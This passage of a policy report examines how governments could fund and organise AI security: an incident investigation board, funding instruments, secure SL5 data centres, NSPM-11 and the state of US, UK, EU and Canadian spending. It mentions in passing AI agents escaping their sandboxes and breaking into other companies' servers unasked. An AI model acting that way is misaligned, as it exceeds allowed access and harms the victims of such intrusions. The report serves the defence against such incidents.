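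Egan and colleagues also want AI companies to join a planned centre where critical infrastructure industries would share warnings about AI threats. They suggest talks with allies, and even China, about how to handle incidents, because an AI agent can cross a border in seconds.

### An investigation board

Someone also has to find out why an incident happened. Johnson (2026) points out in *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks* that AI companies largely control the investigations of their own failures, including how much outside evaluators can see and for how long.

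The closest American precedent is the Cyber Safety Review Board, created under a 2021 executive order. Egan and colleagues describe its investigation of a 2023 breach in which Chinese state-backed hackers got into US officials' email through Microsoft. Microsoft had publicly given the wrong cause. The board blamed a series of avoidable errors and a poor security culture. The investigation is good evidence that outsiders can add to a company's own account of a breach, but the report took nearly a year.

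The board completed only three major investigations. Its members worked part-time, and it couldn't compel companies to give evidence, which became a problem when it investigated Chinese intrusions into telephone networks. DHS drafted a law in 2023 to make the board permanent, but Congress didn't pass it. The Trump administration dismissed the members in early 2025.

In 2026 members of Congress introduced two bills to create a replacement. Senator Ed Markey, a Democrat, introduced the first in September. Morgan Luttrell, a Republican, and Ritchie Torres, a Democrat, introduced the ROOT CAUSE Act on 18 November. Infosecurity Magazine's *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents* and ExecutiveGov describe its main terms.

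| | CNAS proposal | Markey's bill | ROOT CAUSE Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Position | A successor to the old board | An independent body that coordinates with the commerce secretary | Inside CISA |
| Members | Full-time, from government and industry | Five, whom the president appoints and the Senate confirms | Rules on membership and conflicts of interest |
| Power to compel evidence | Yes | Yes | Rules on access to information; published summaries mention no subpoena power |
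| Liability | Protection for companies, to encourage cooperation | The board assigns no fault | The board assigns no civil or criminal liability |
| Publication | As much as possible without revealing secrets | Public findings and recommendations | Rules to protect sensitive material |

If the ROOT CAUSE board can't compel evidence, it will have the old board's main weakness. Its position is also awkward because CISA depends on companies to share information voluntarily and may not want to offend them, and because the board might have to investigate CISA's own response to an incident.

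Engineers will probably say more if the liability terms keep their words from being used against their employer, but victims may feel that the company has escaped blame. Existing criminal law may not help victims. Johnson notes that the main US hacking statute requires an intent to enter a computer without permission, and that in many of the 2026 cases no person had asked the agent to break in. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a non-profit, told the December hearing that people had still designed the sandboxes, issued the credentials and supervised the runs. He thinks the law can hold them to a standard of reasonable care.

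Aviation offers a workable compromise. US courts can't admit the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages, but victims can still sue and prove the facts in other ways. A similar board for AI could protect what witnesses told it, while courts could still obtain the company's logs.

Deciding what to keep secret is harder after a weight theft than after an escape. A full account of how the thief reached the weights would help other thieves and might expose an intelligence source. The board could wait until developers had repaired the flaw, then publish the causes and reserve the technical details for people with security clearances. Governments and companies may also use secrecy to avoid embarrassment. During the Medicare case, the agency's security chief planned to ask OpenAI to publish nothing without mutual agreement. A fixed date for publishing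 at least a summary would limit such delays.

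## Ways to spend public money on AI security

The measures described so far range from a reporting line with one telephone number to secure data centres that cost tens of billions of dollars. Governments have at least seven ways to pay for them. The times in this table are rough estimates.

| Instrument | What it buys | Likely time | Who owns the result | How to check additionality | How it tends to fail |
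| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Research grants and contracts | Knowledge, designs, prototypes | Months to award, years to a product | Usually the researchers or their company | Ask who else has offered to fund the work | Nobody turns the prototype into a product |
| Technology transfer | Methods that agencies already use | Months for a licence, years to reach a chip | The government, which licenses it | Confirm that nothing similar is on sale | Secrecy keeps it from the engineers who need it |
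| Help in kind | Vetting, warnings, attack exercises | Weeks or months if the staff exist | The developer keeps the repairs, the agency its methods | Ask whether any company sells the service | Too few staff, or too little trust |
| Secure data centres | A protected place to run or train models | Two or three years for a pilot, five or more for a full-scale site | The government | Compare with what developers are already building | Overruns, or a site out of date on completion |
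| Purchasing rules | Better security at suppliers | Several years | The supplier | Compare suppliers' security before and after | Companies that don't need the contract ignore the rule |
| Tax credits and cost sharing | A discount on security spending | A year or two | The company | Pay only for spending above a baseline | Paying for what the company had already planned |
| Equity stakes | A share of future profits | Months | The company owns the security, the state owns shares | Trace what the company did with the money | The state profits from weaker rules |

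### Research and government technology

Small, fast grants suit work whose outcome nobody can specify yet, such as new ways to read a model's internal activity. *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies* (Kraprayoon, 2025) cites an earlier US National Science Foundation programme of such grants, in which more than 10% of projects led to transformative results. That is a good record for exploratory research, although the figure doesn't measure how many results reached a product.

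Once engineers can describe the product they need, an advance market commitment may work better. The government promises to buy a product at a set price if anyone makes one that passes a test. For example, it might offer $1,000 each for the first 100,000 tamper-proof modules that withstand an attack by an independent laboratory. This would cost $100 million if a company succeeded and almost nothing if every company failed. The details of the test have to be hard to predict, or companies will design products to pass it rather than to stop real attackers. Small firms may also need a grant to get started, because they have to pay their engineers before they have a product to sell.

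Technology transfer can be cheaper still, because taxpayers have already paid for the research. America's first commercial nuclear power plant used a reactor from the US Navy. According to IFP's *Special Compute Zones*, construction began ten months after President Eisenhower's 1953 speech on civilian nuclear power and finished three years later. The closest equivalent for AI would be the military's methods of protecting electronics against tampering. Agencies have reason to withhold these methods, because a spy who learned them from a chipmaker might find it easier to take apart American weapons. Licensing them only to engineers with security clearances would reduce the danger but exclude many smaller companies.

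### Help from intelligence agencies

Intelligence agencies could also help design secure networks, track shipments of chips and screen equipment on arrival. This help would clearly add to what the market provides, because no company can sell a developer the contents of an intelligence file. It would mainly require the agencies' time, so promising it without funding more staff would take people away from other work.

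One precedent is the NSA's work with industry on technical standards. NSA's *Center for Cybersecurity Standards* describes the agency's part in the bodies that set rules for 5G mobile networks and internet security. But developers might hesitate to work with the agency. In 2014 NIST withdrew a method of generating random numbers for encryption after press reports based on leaked documents suggested that the NSA had built a backdoor into it. Developers should therefore be free to have their own experts examine anything an agency supplies.

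### Secure data centres

The US national laboratories offer a working model for a public data centre. The Department of Energy (DOE) owns most of the sites and equipment, contractors run them, and outside researchers can apply to use the machines. *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a memo from the Federation of American Scientists, estimates that a standard DOE supercomputing facility costs $400–600 million to build and that the computing centre at Oak Ridge National Laboratory costs about $200–300 million a year to run. At the midpoints of those ranges, five years of operation would cost $1.25 billion, two and a half times as much as construction.

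Large projects can also run late and over budget. The Vogtle nuclear plant in Georgia was finished seven years late and $17 billion over budget, according to *Special Compute Zones*. A similar delay would be worse for an AI data centre, because its chips last only about four years. A government that ordered them at the start would have to replace them before the building opened.

A public pilot should test things that the SL5 Task Force's trials with mock data centres probably can't, such as staff with government vetting and attacks by intelligence agencies. It would add little if it repeated those trials.

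### Purchasing rules

A government that buys AI can refuse to buy from insecure suppliers. The Pentagon does this through its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which requires contractors to show that they protect sensitive information before they can win certain contracts. According to Mondaq's *CMMC for AI?*, the programme began with the defence law for 2020 and took years to finish, and many contractors still weren't ready when it took effect.

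A Senate bill from September 2026 would require some of the Pentagon's AI suppliers to report on their security. The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026) reports that it would cover companies with Pentagon AI contracts worth at least $100 million in total, if they or the makers of the models they use had spent at least $1 billion on AI research over three years. When bidding, these companies would have to describe their vetting, access controls and defences against theft of the weights, and they would have to recertify this every 90 days. They would also have to report within 72 hours anything that posed an acute risk to national security. The bill would give officials much better information, but it doesn't set a security level that suppliers must reach.

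If the government requires security measures in its purchasing contracts, it doesn't have to design a subsidy, but the contract has to be worth more to the supplier than the measures cost. In 2025 the Pentagon announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with four frontier developers, which is too little to persuade a company to adopt the $1 billion measure in the earlier example. Companies can also do without the contracts. Anthropic was not among the eight companies in the Pentagon's May 2026 agreements, so rules attached to those agreements wouldn't have improved its security.

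### Tax credits, cost sharing and equity

A tax credit is simple to run because companies choose the measures and claim the money afterwards, but this also means it often pays for security they would have bought anyway. Suppose a developer plans to spend $800 million on security, and a 25% credit leads it to spend $900 million. Taxpayers pay $225 million for $100 million of extra security. If the credit applied only to spending above $800 million, they would pay $25 million. But a fast-growing company will exceed last year's spending even without the credit, so officials would have to keep raising the baseline.

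Tax breaks for data centres have a discouraging record. FAS's *Emerging Technology* cites a finding that at least ten US states each lost over $100 million a year in revenue because of them. A bill Senator Mark Warner introduced in July 2026 would require data centres to meet efficiency and sustainability standards to qualify for tax benefits, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Congress could attach a security standard in the same way.

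With cost sharing, officials approve each project before the government pays part of its cost. The US government's 2009 smart-grid grants worked this way and required every recipient to have a cybersecurity plan. Reviewing each project makes cost sharing slower than a tax credit but much less wasteful, because officials can reject projects that the company has already budgeted for.

Buying equity is the least suitable way to pay for security. In 2025 the US government invested $8.9 billion in the chipmaker Intel for about 9.9% of its common stock and received no board seat, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. A similar stake in an AI developer would give officials no say over who could access the model weights. *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that in May 2026 the Commerce Department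 agreed to give nine quantum-computing companies $2.013 billion in grants in exchange for shares. Shares like these may earn taxpayers a return if a company does well, but any security obligations have to come from a separate contract.

According to *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake* (Moon, 2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has floated the idea of leading AI companies giving 5% of their equity to US public funds. OpenAI's 5% would be worth $70 billion at the $1.4 trillion valuation it was seeking. The government would then have a reason to avoid strict rules, since a security requirement that lowered the company's value by 1% would cost the public fund $700 million. *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (Zuckerman, 2026) suggests that the companies may be seeking insurance against regulation.

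### What to ask in return

Governments can offer companies support other than cash in return for better security. *Special Compute Zones* proposes that the US government help finance power plants and speed up permits for very large AI data centres, on condition that the companies protect the data centres against the most sophisticated attackers.

The proposal's figures suggest that companies would value the speed. A data centre built around NVIDIA's H100 chips cost about $45,000 per chip, or $11,250 a year over a four-year life, while the electricity for each chip cost about $550 a year. If 100,000 chips stood idle for six months waiting for power, the owner would lose about $560 million of their value, or ten years of electricity bills. A company in that position might accept expensive security conditions in exchange for an earlier connection. But companies that already have power would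 have no reason to agree, and a hurried environmental review might harm people living near the site.

Chips could give a government even more leverage. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) suggests allowing developers to accumulate large numbers of advanced chips only if they accept oversight. No frontier developer could ignore that condition, but it would amount to regulation and would need legal authority and a fair way to appeal.

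Conditions also need a penalty. Under the CHIPS Act, which subsidises American chip factories, the Commerce Department can demand regular reports on security and take money back from companies that break the terms. For AI security, a reasonable contract would require a developer to:

- meet a basic security level at its own expense before it receives any money;
- admit independent inspectors and attack teams, and publish a summary of what they find;
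- report thefts and escapes by a fixed deadline, even if the law doesn't require it;
- share repairs with other developers, except for details that would help an attacker;
- repay the money if it fails a retest or moves the protected work to a less secure site.

Very strict terms may drive away the developers that most need help. The state can insist on strict terms more easily when it offers something developers can't get elsewhere, such as access to intelligence.

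### The proposed sprint to SL5

The broadest plan for using these instruments is the national sprint that Nevo proposed in 2025 for the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. The White House National Security Council and Office of Science and Technology Policy would coordinate the sprint over two or three years. The plan divides the work into five areas. In the table below, CAISI stands for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

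| Area | Main work | Agencies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Software | Audit the code developers rely on, rewrite risky programs and prove important parts correct | The NSA's Joint Federated Assurance Center and Cybersecurity Directorate, with CISA, for audits; DARPA for rewriting and proofs |
| Hardware | Pass on government technology, develop new protections, and map and secure the supply chain | The Small Business Administration's research programmes for transfer; CISA or CAISI for test facilities; NSF and DARPA for research; the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security for mapping |
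| Personnel | Screen staff, control access and protect people from threats | CISA, with the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency for screening and CAISI for access controls |
| Facilities | Study, test and then build secure data centres | CAISI, the Defense Department and DOE for the study; Defense or DOE for the pilot; the same two, with Homeland Security and Commerce, for full-scale sites |
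| Integrated operations | Attack developers' systems every quarter, collect intelligence on threats and share warnings | The NSA, CIA and Cyber Command for the attacks; the wider intelligence community for the warnings |

Nevo asks researchers developing new hardware to reach at least the fifth of nine technology readiness levels, at which a component works in realistic conditions. This target is useful because companies rarely invest in a device that has worked only on a laboratory bench.

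The pilot data centres, which would run only finished models, would test components, train staff and handle sensitive work for government clients. In an emergency, they could also securely house a model that turned out to be dangerous after training. The government would commit tens of billions of dollars to full-scale sites only after a successful pilot.

More than a dozen agencies would take part, so a delay at one could hold up the others. Nevo replies that each action is worth taking even without the central process, which seems right for audits and supplier mapping. That argument is weaker for the data centres, which need vetted staff, trustworthy equipment and tested software at the same time. The proposal gives costs only for the full-scale sites, so Congress couldn't use it as a budget.

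### The Federation's centre and consortium

FAS proposes turning CAISI into a larger national centre, "CAISI+", that would test frontier models for dangerous abilities, warn the president of emergencies and fund research. Some tests need direct access to the weights, so the centre would have its own air-gapped SL5 facility and borrow DOE computers for less sensitive work. Kraprayoon's memo, also for FAS, proposes a research consortium of government, companies and universities.

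| | Nevo's sprint | FAS's centre | Kraprayoon's consortium |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main aim | Make SL5 protection available to developers and government | Let the government test dangerous models safely | Produce research that companies are unlikely to fund |
| Lead | The White House | The Commerce Department | DARPA and NSF |
| Cost | Tens of billions of dollars for full-scale sites | $155–275 million to set up, then $67–155 million a year | No total; agencies could start by moving 5–10% of existing AI research funds |
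| Secure computing | Pilots, then full-scale sites | A cluster of perhaps 128 to 512 chips | None of its own |
| Ownership | The government owns the sites | The government | Companies keep commercial rights; the government can use results for its own purposes |
| Review | A pilot before full-scale construction | The Government Accountability Office (GAO) after three years | A yearly survey of progress |

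The centre would protect the government's copy of a model but not the developer's, so it can't replace the sprint, but it could serve as a pilot for it. An H100 chip holds 80 gigabytes, so 512 of them could hold about 40 copies of a one-terabyte model, or fewer after leaving room for working memory. That is plenty for testing and emergency work. Training needs many more chips, and FAS notes that Meta used 16,000 H100s for one of its 2024 models.

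FAS's timetable looks optimistic. Construction of the SL5 facility would begin 12 to 18 months in, but the centre would be at full capacity from month 18. The setup budget is also below the cost of an ordinary DOE supercomputing facility. The small cluster explains part of the difference, since 512 chips at $45,000 each cost only $23 million. But nobody has built an SL5 facility, so its cost could easily exceed the estimate.

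The consortium is the easiest of the three to start. DARPA and NSF could use "other transaction" agreements, which avoid many ordinary procurement rules. Companies would contribute computing time and access to models in return for early use of the results. But if they also keep all the commercial rights, one developer might charge its rivals for a defence that taxpayers helped fund. As an alternative, Kraprayoon mentions a patent pool, which gives companies access to all the patents through one agreement. This would suit defences that every developer needs.

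### When early preparation pays

Because the slowest parts of SL5 take years, a government may have to pay for them before it knows whether anyone will need them. To use invented numbers, suppose it can spend $2 billion now on designs, chip features and a secure site. If SL5 then proves necessary, protection is ready at once. Without that preparation, the country would be unprotected for two years, with expected harm of $10 billion a year.

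Preparation costs $2 billion and avoids $20 billion of harm, but only if SL5 is needed. Its expected benefit therefore exceeds its cost when the chance that SL5 will be needed is above 10%. At a 30% chance, the expected benefit is $6 billion, three times the cost. At 5%, it is only $1 billion, and the government should wait.

The 10% threshold is slightly too high, because the government would have to spend the $2 billion later anyway if SL5 proved necessary. Spending early wastes money only if the need never arises, which lowers the threshold to about 9%.

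The estimate of harm matters much more. The worked example earlier in the report had a 5% yearly chance of a theft costing society $100 billion. That is $5 billion a year in expected harm, or $10 billion over two years, so preparation pays only if the chance of needing SL5 is above 20%. The price of preparation matters just as much. If it meant building full-scale sites for $20 billion, and expected harm were $10 billion a year, it wouldn't pay unless SL5 was certain to be needed. These numbers support early design work and a pilot, but not early large-scale construction.

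A facility can also be obsolete on completion. New chips might need more power and cooling than the building provides, or attackers might have found a way around its defences. If it then avoids none of the harm, the chance of need has to be higher to justify the same $2 billion:

| Chance that the facility is obsolete on completion | Chance of need above which the spending pays |
| --- | --- |
| 0% | 10% |
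| 25% | 13% |
| 50% | 20% |
| 75% | 40% |
| 90% | 100% |
| 100% | Never |

The last row is too pessimistic if part of the work remains useful. Suppose the land, the power connection and the vetted staff would shorten the unprotected period by six months even if the building was useless. That would save $5 billion, so the spending would be worthwhile if the chance of need was above 40%, even if obsolescence was certain.

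A feasibility study can reduce the risk before the government spends most of the money. Suppose there is a 15% chance that a design will be needed and a 50% chance that it will become obsolete. Spending the full $2 billion gives an expected benefit of 0.15 × 0.5 × $20 billion, or $1.5 billion, for a net loss of $0.5 billion. Now suppose the government spends the first $0.2 billion on a study that reliably shows whether the design will last. Half the time it stops there, and otherwise it spends the remaining $1.8 billion for an expected benefit of $3 billion, a gain of $1.2 billion. The average net gain is 0.5 × $1.2 billion − $0.2 billion, or $0.4 billion. A real study would be less reliable and would take time, but it could make a bad investment worthwhile.

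The government should buy space, shielding and power connections first because they keep their value for a long time. Chips with a four-year life lose half of it if they sit unused for two years before an emergency, so the government should secure the right to buy them and pay for them as late as it can.

### Deciding what to fund first

A government could order its spending like this:

1. Remove anything that developers should buy themselves or that a rule could require, such as software updates.
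2. Put shared needs first. If five developers would each spend $50 million on the same simulated internet, one public version could save up to $200 million. A tool that only one company can use should come near the bottom, unless that company's failure would endanger everyone.
3. Among the shared needs, start with the longest lead times. If protection has to work by the end of 2029 and a new chip feature takes three years, engineers have to specify it by the end of 2026. An attack exercise that takes a year to arrange can wait until 2028.
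4. Pay for studies and pilots before large construction, and write down beforehand which results would stop the project. After a pilot, its managers and contractors will have reasons to call almost any result a success.
5. Pay for tested results. A contractor might receive 20% of the price for an approved design, 30% for a working prototype and the last 50% after independent attackers have failed to break it within an agreed time and budget. Smaller firms may need more of the money earlier.
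6. Sign the conditions before the first payment, while the company still wants the money. The contract should also set a date for an outside review, as FAS does with the GAO, and end the funding unless the review finds that security has improved.

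## What governments have ordered and funded so far

By early December 2026, the US government had ordered several of the measures that Nevo's sprint calls for but had provided little publicly visible funding for them.

A president can order agencies to start a programme, but they can pay for it only with money Congress has given them. Congress normally passes both an authorization, which permits a programme and may name a sum, and an appropriation, which lets the agency spend. If Congress authorized $100 million a year for attack exercises but appropriated nothing, no exercises would take place. Once it has the money, the agency still has to hire people or sign contracts before security improves.

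### The executive order of 2 June

Executive Order 14409, available in the policy archive AGORA as *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026), is mostly about defending computers outside AI companies against AI. The order gave CISA 30 days to speed up the defence of civilian agencies and help organisations such as rural hospitals and community banks get security tools. It also told the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to form a clearinghouse where AI companies and infrastructure operators would coordinate finding software flaws and distributing fixes. AI developers would benefit too, because they use much of the same software.

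Under the same order, the NSA's director decides which new models are good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can volunteer to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The government must protect what it receives against hackers and its own insiders. The order rules out using this scheme to create a compulsory licence.

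The order assigns only the cost of its publication to a particular department. Everything else depends on existing appropriations. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the Treasury did not specifically request money for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget, and that nobody has explained who will pay for the extra tools for states and local authorities.

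The voluntary testing scheme was due by 1 August and seems to have started. *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on 27 August that the NSA was taking a key role in it, although the agency's deputy director didn't name the participating companies. In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give their newest models to the UK's AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*.

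These tests can show defenders what a model can do, but they don't protect its weights. They may even give attackers another target. The Congressional Research Service warns that attackers could go after the sensitive model details that federal agencies collect.

### Memorandum NSPM-11

Trump signed a second document on 5 June, and it deals much more directly with protecting developers. White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) tells the Pentagon, the Department of Energy, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA to form partnerships with willing companies through the NSA's AI Security Center. The help may include:

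- sharing intelligence about threats;
- joint attack exercises;
- vetting staff;
- security research that companies can't do alone;
- better physical and digital security at data centres;
- technical support like that given to defence contractors.

This list closely matches what developers can't buy for themselves. But the word "may" makes every item optional, so the agencies could meet the instruction by sharing a few threat reports.

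The memorandum also calls for a plan to give national security agencies enough computing power, including high-security facilities and an AI test range. Both are for the government's own use. Developers would have no right to store their weights in the facilities or test their agents on the range, although the agencies could allow it.

The memorandum contains no dollar figure, and all of it is subject to appropriations. Its definition of AI incident response covers data loss and poor performance. Stolen weights would count as data loss, but an agent that works well and breaks into another company's server fits neither category easily.

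| Task | Deadline | Does the memorandum call for publication? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plan for computing power, secure facilities and the test range | 3 September | It doesn't say |
| Annex on sensitive issues | 3 September | No, the annex is classified |
| Partnerships with developers | 3 October | It doesn't say |
| Joint strategy with basic AI security practices for national security agencies | 3 October | Yes, after White House review |
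| Standard methods for testing AI, including high-security systems | 3 October | Where appropriate, after White House review |

It isn't clear which of these deadlines the agencies met. They could have finished the plan and signed the partnerships without announcing either, and the White House may still be reviewing the strategy and test methods. Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, reported in August that officials and companies were working on secret safety measures, while lawmakers criticised the government's approach as "ad-hoc". For a firmer answer, a legislator could ask each agency in a closed session for the signed agreements and the number of staff assigned to them.

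Meeting the September deadline would have produced only a plan. By the earlier estimates, a pilot facility would take two or three years to build.

The partnerships also depend on trust, and there is little between the Pentagon and Anthropic. Nguyen and Horowitz, in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, write that Anthropic refused to drop contract terms that barred the use of its models for lethal autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk. NSPM-11 tells agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, though agencies can make exceptions for up to a year, for example to keep sharing threat intelligence. A developer in such a dispute may hesitate to let the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, attack its systems to find weaknesses.

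### The defence bills

The defence authorization act for 2026, which became law in December 2025, requires the Pentagon to write a security framework for the AI it buys. The framework must cover risks from staff and suppliers, tampering and theft, and set stricter protections for the most capable systems. The Pentagon would enforce it through contracts, so the framework has the same weakness as other purchasing rules.

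The National Defense Authorization Act for 2027 isn't law yet. By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a push from both parties to add limits on selling advanced chips to China. Such limits would not prevent the theft of model weights or insights, but they would leave a thief in China with less computing power to exploit them.

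Funding is just as unsettled, because the 2027 fiscal year began on 1 October without a defence appropriation. Agencies are relying on a stopgap law that lasts until 11 December, and Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) says the risk of a stopgap for the whole year has risen. Stopgaps normally hold spending near the previous year's level and forbid new programmes unless Congress grants an exception. This particularly affects NSPM-11 because much of what it orders is new.

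The administration has also requested $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure. According to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*, it made the request through budget reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass some spending by a simple majority. In November the senior Democrat on the Senate's defence spending panel said Congress was "out of time" for reconciliation, according to Defense Daily's *$3.7 Billion Boost for NSSL Largest Recommended Increase for DAF*. Democrats take control of both chambers in January, after which Republicans will need Democratic votes to pass the request.

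If Congress granted the $46 billion, the money would mainly buy computing capacity. MeriTalk doesn't describe it as security funding, and a government data centre can be as poorly protected as a private one. One percent of it, or $460 million, would cover FAS's highest estimate for building its proposed testing centre, plus more than a year of running it.

The Senate's draft defence bill for 2027 would spend about $1.07 trillion. In its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, the Senate Appropriations Committee argues that one-off funding can't replace steady annual funding. The committee is discussing weapons and readiness, but the point also applies to AI security, because guards, vetting and attack exercises have to be paid for every year, unlike a shielded wall.

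### CAISI, CISA and the September accord

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the civilian body that tests AI models, is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) and receives $10 million a year, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. Egan and colleagues estimate a cost of $342,000 per person, so this budget would pay for about 29 staff and nothing else. FAS's proposed version of the centre would cost $67–155 million a year to run.

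The centre also lacks a permanent leader. The government hired a director in April and fired him within days, and his successor resigned after a few months. AP reports that the centre has stopped publishing its research and that officials recently asked its staff to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear that the White House will tone down findings that the industry dislikes. Others think that being closer to the president might bring the centre more money.

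In June the House Science Committee approved a bill that would write the centre into law and authorize funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). This would make the centre harder for a president to abolish, but Congress would still have to appropriate the money.

CISA is much larger but is losing staff. In June, Horizon's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* reported that the agency had lost about a third of its staff in a year and was on its third acting director. Horizon places technical experts in government, so it has an interest in publicising shortages, but a loss of that size is hard to dismiss. If the workload stayed the same, each remaining employee would have about 50% more to do, before counting the new tasks in the June order.

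On 29 September Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on what Trump calls "super intelligence". It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary, so a company that didn't comply would risk damage to its reputation but not a fine. The auditors could still be useful if they tested whether model weights were secure and published a summary of their findings.

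### Britain, the EU and Canada

AP puts CAISSI's budget at about one-eighth of that of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which implies that AISI gets roughly $80 million a year. AISI mostly tests models and researches safety, and it doesn't guard developers' data centres. Its larger budget doesn't guarantee access to models either. According to Mint, Anthropic didn't give AISI Claude Mythos 5.1, saying that only a set of US organisations could have it. AISI did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

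Britain's Laboratory for AI Security Research is more relevant to weight security. It brings together intelligence specialists, universities and companies to study attacks on AI systems as well as attacks that use AI. The government launched it in November 2024 with an initial £8.22 million, which would pay for useful research but not for a secure building.

The European Union relies mainly on law. Its AI Act requires providers of the riskiest general-purpose models to protect the models and their physical infrastructure at their own expense. In 2025 the European Commission also sought contractors for about €9 million of technical work on the risks of such models, including their use in cyberattacks. The work helps officials assess models and enforce the Act.

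In 2024, Canada announced C$50 million over five years for an AI safety institute. Like its British and American counterparts, the institute mostly studies the harm that models might cause to others.

### The record so far

| Country | Programme | Sum | Whom it defends | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US | Executive Order 14409 and its clearinghouse | None in the order | Mostly others against AI | In force, using existing money |
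| US | NSPM-11 partnerships | None in the memorandum | AI systems | Ordered, subject to appropriations |
| US | NSPM-11 secure facilities and test range | None in the memorandum | AI systems the government uses | Plan ordered, subject to appropriations |
| US | Pentagon framework for AI suppliers | None from the authorization itself | AI systems the Pentagon buys | Law since December 2025 |
| US | Government-owned AI infrastructure | $46 billion | Neither, mainly computing capacity | Requested, not appropriated |
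| US | CAISSI | $10 million a year | Mostly others, by testing models | Funded |
| US | White House accord | None | Both | Signed, voluntary |
| UK | AISI | About $80 million a year | Mostly others, by testing models | Funded |
| UK | AISI resilience grants | Up to £4 million | Others | Awarded |
| UK | Laboratory for AI Security Research | £8.22 million at launch | Both | Announced in 2024 |
| EU | Technical work on model risks | About €9 million | Mostly others | Put out to tender in 2025 |
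| Canada | AI safety institute | C$50 million over five years | Mostly others | Announced in 2024 |

None of the sums in the table is mainly for protecting a developer's weights. Governments may still be spending money on this. The NSA's budget is classified, so outsiders can't see what its AI Security Center spends or how many people it can send to a developer. The British intelligence agencies don't publish that kind of detail either.

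The sums also measure different things, so adding up the column would give a meaningless total. AISI's $80 million is an annual budget, while the British laboratory's £8.22 million was a starting grant and is a poor guide to its current budget.

### Money compared with need

| Measure | Position in the United States |
| --- | --- |
| Translating old software into safer languages | Has money, through DARPA's TRACTOR |
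| Testing what new models can do | Has money, but little of it at the civilian centre |
| Threat warnings, vetting, attack exercises and joint research for developers | Mandate in NSPM-11, without a published sum |
| Secure data centres | Mandate for a plan |
| A shared test range for AI agents | Mandate for a plan, limited to national security uses |
| One place to report an agent's escape | Neither in the June documents |
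| A response team for victims of AI agents | Neither in the June documents |
| A map of the chip supply chain | Neither in the June documents |
| A permanent board to investigate incidents | Neither, though two bills propose one |

The row on help for developers matters most, because companies can't buy much of that help elsewhere. A mandate can still be far from a working programme, as with attack exercises. Quarterly exercises at five developers would need 14 teams. With ten people per team at $342,000 each, the teams would cost about $48 million a year. The NSA might be able to fund this from its existing budget, but it would have to take people off other work, and skilled attackers are scarce.

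Several of the measures that governments have neither ordered nor funded are cheap, such as the response team and the reporting point, so their absence is harder to excuse than the lack of a full-scale SL5 site. The clearinghouse could perhaps serve as the reporting point, since it will already be receiving urgent messages about software flaws. It would need staff around the clock and permission to contact foreign victims.

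### Voluntary partnership or binding rules

The administration argues that heavy regulation would stifle the industry that gives the United States its lead. The White House's *Fact Sheet* presents NSPM-11 as an offer of partnerships to willing companies. This approach lets agencies begin without waiting for a new law and change the help they offer as attackers change their methods. A company may also be more open about its weaknesses with an agency that can't fine it.

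Companies with the most to hide are the least likely to accept help they can decline. The Congressional Research Service names three ways the voluntary testing scheme could fail: major developers might stay out, the definition of a covered model might be too narrow, or the review might be too short to find the risks. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that the country shouldn't accept what AI produces on institutional faith without verifiable evidence.

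*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes a binding alternative. NIST, the national laboratories and other agencies would publish a scale of hazard levels within six months, with required safeguards for each, much as the government already does for nuclear facilities and dangerous germs. Independent examiners would work inside the companies, and companies that hid known risks would face penalties. This would settle which security level a given model needs, a question RAND's scheme leaves open. Six months looks very short, though, given that RAND's own experts couldn't agree on what the higher levels should require.

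The government has also used compulsory measures. The Congressional Research Service notes that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities, and Horizon says the Commerce Department used export controls to keep foreigners from accessing a frontier model. Companies have no published standard for knowing in advance what would trigger these measures, and that uncertainty is a fairly good argument for written rules, even for people who want few of them.

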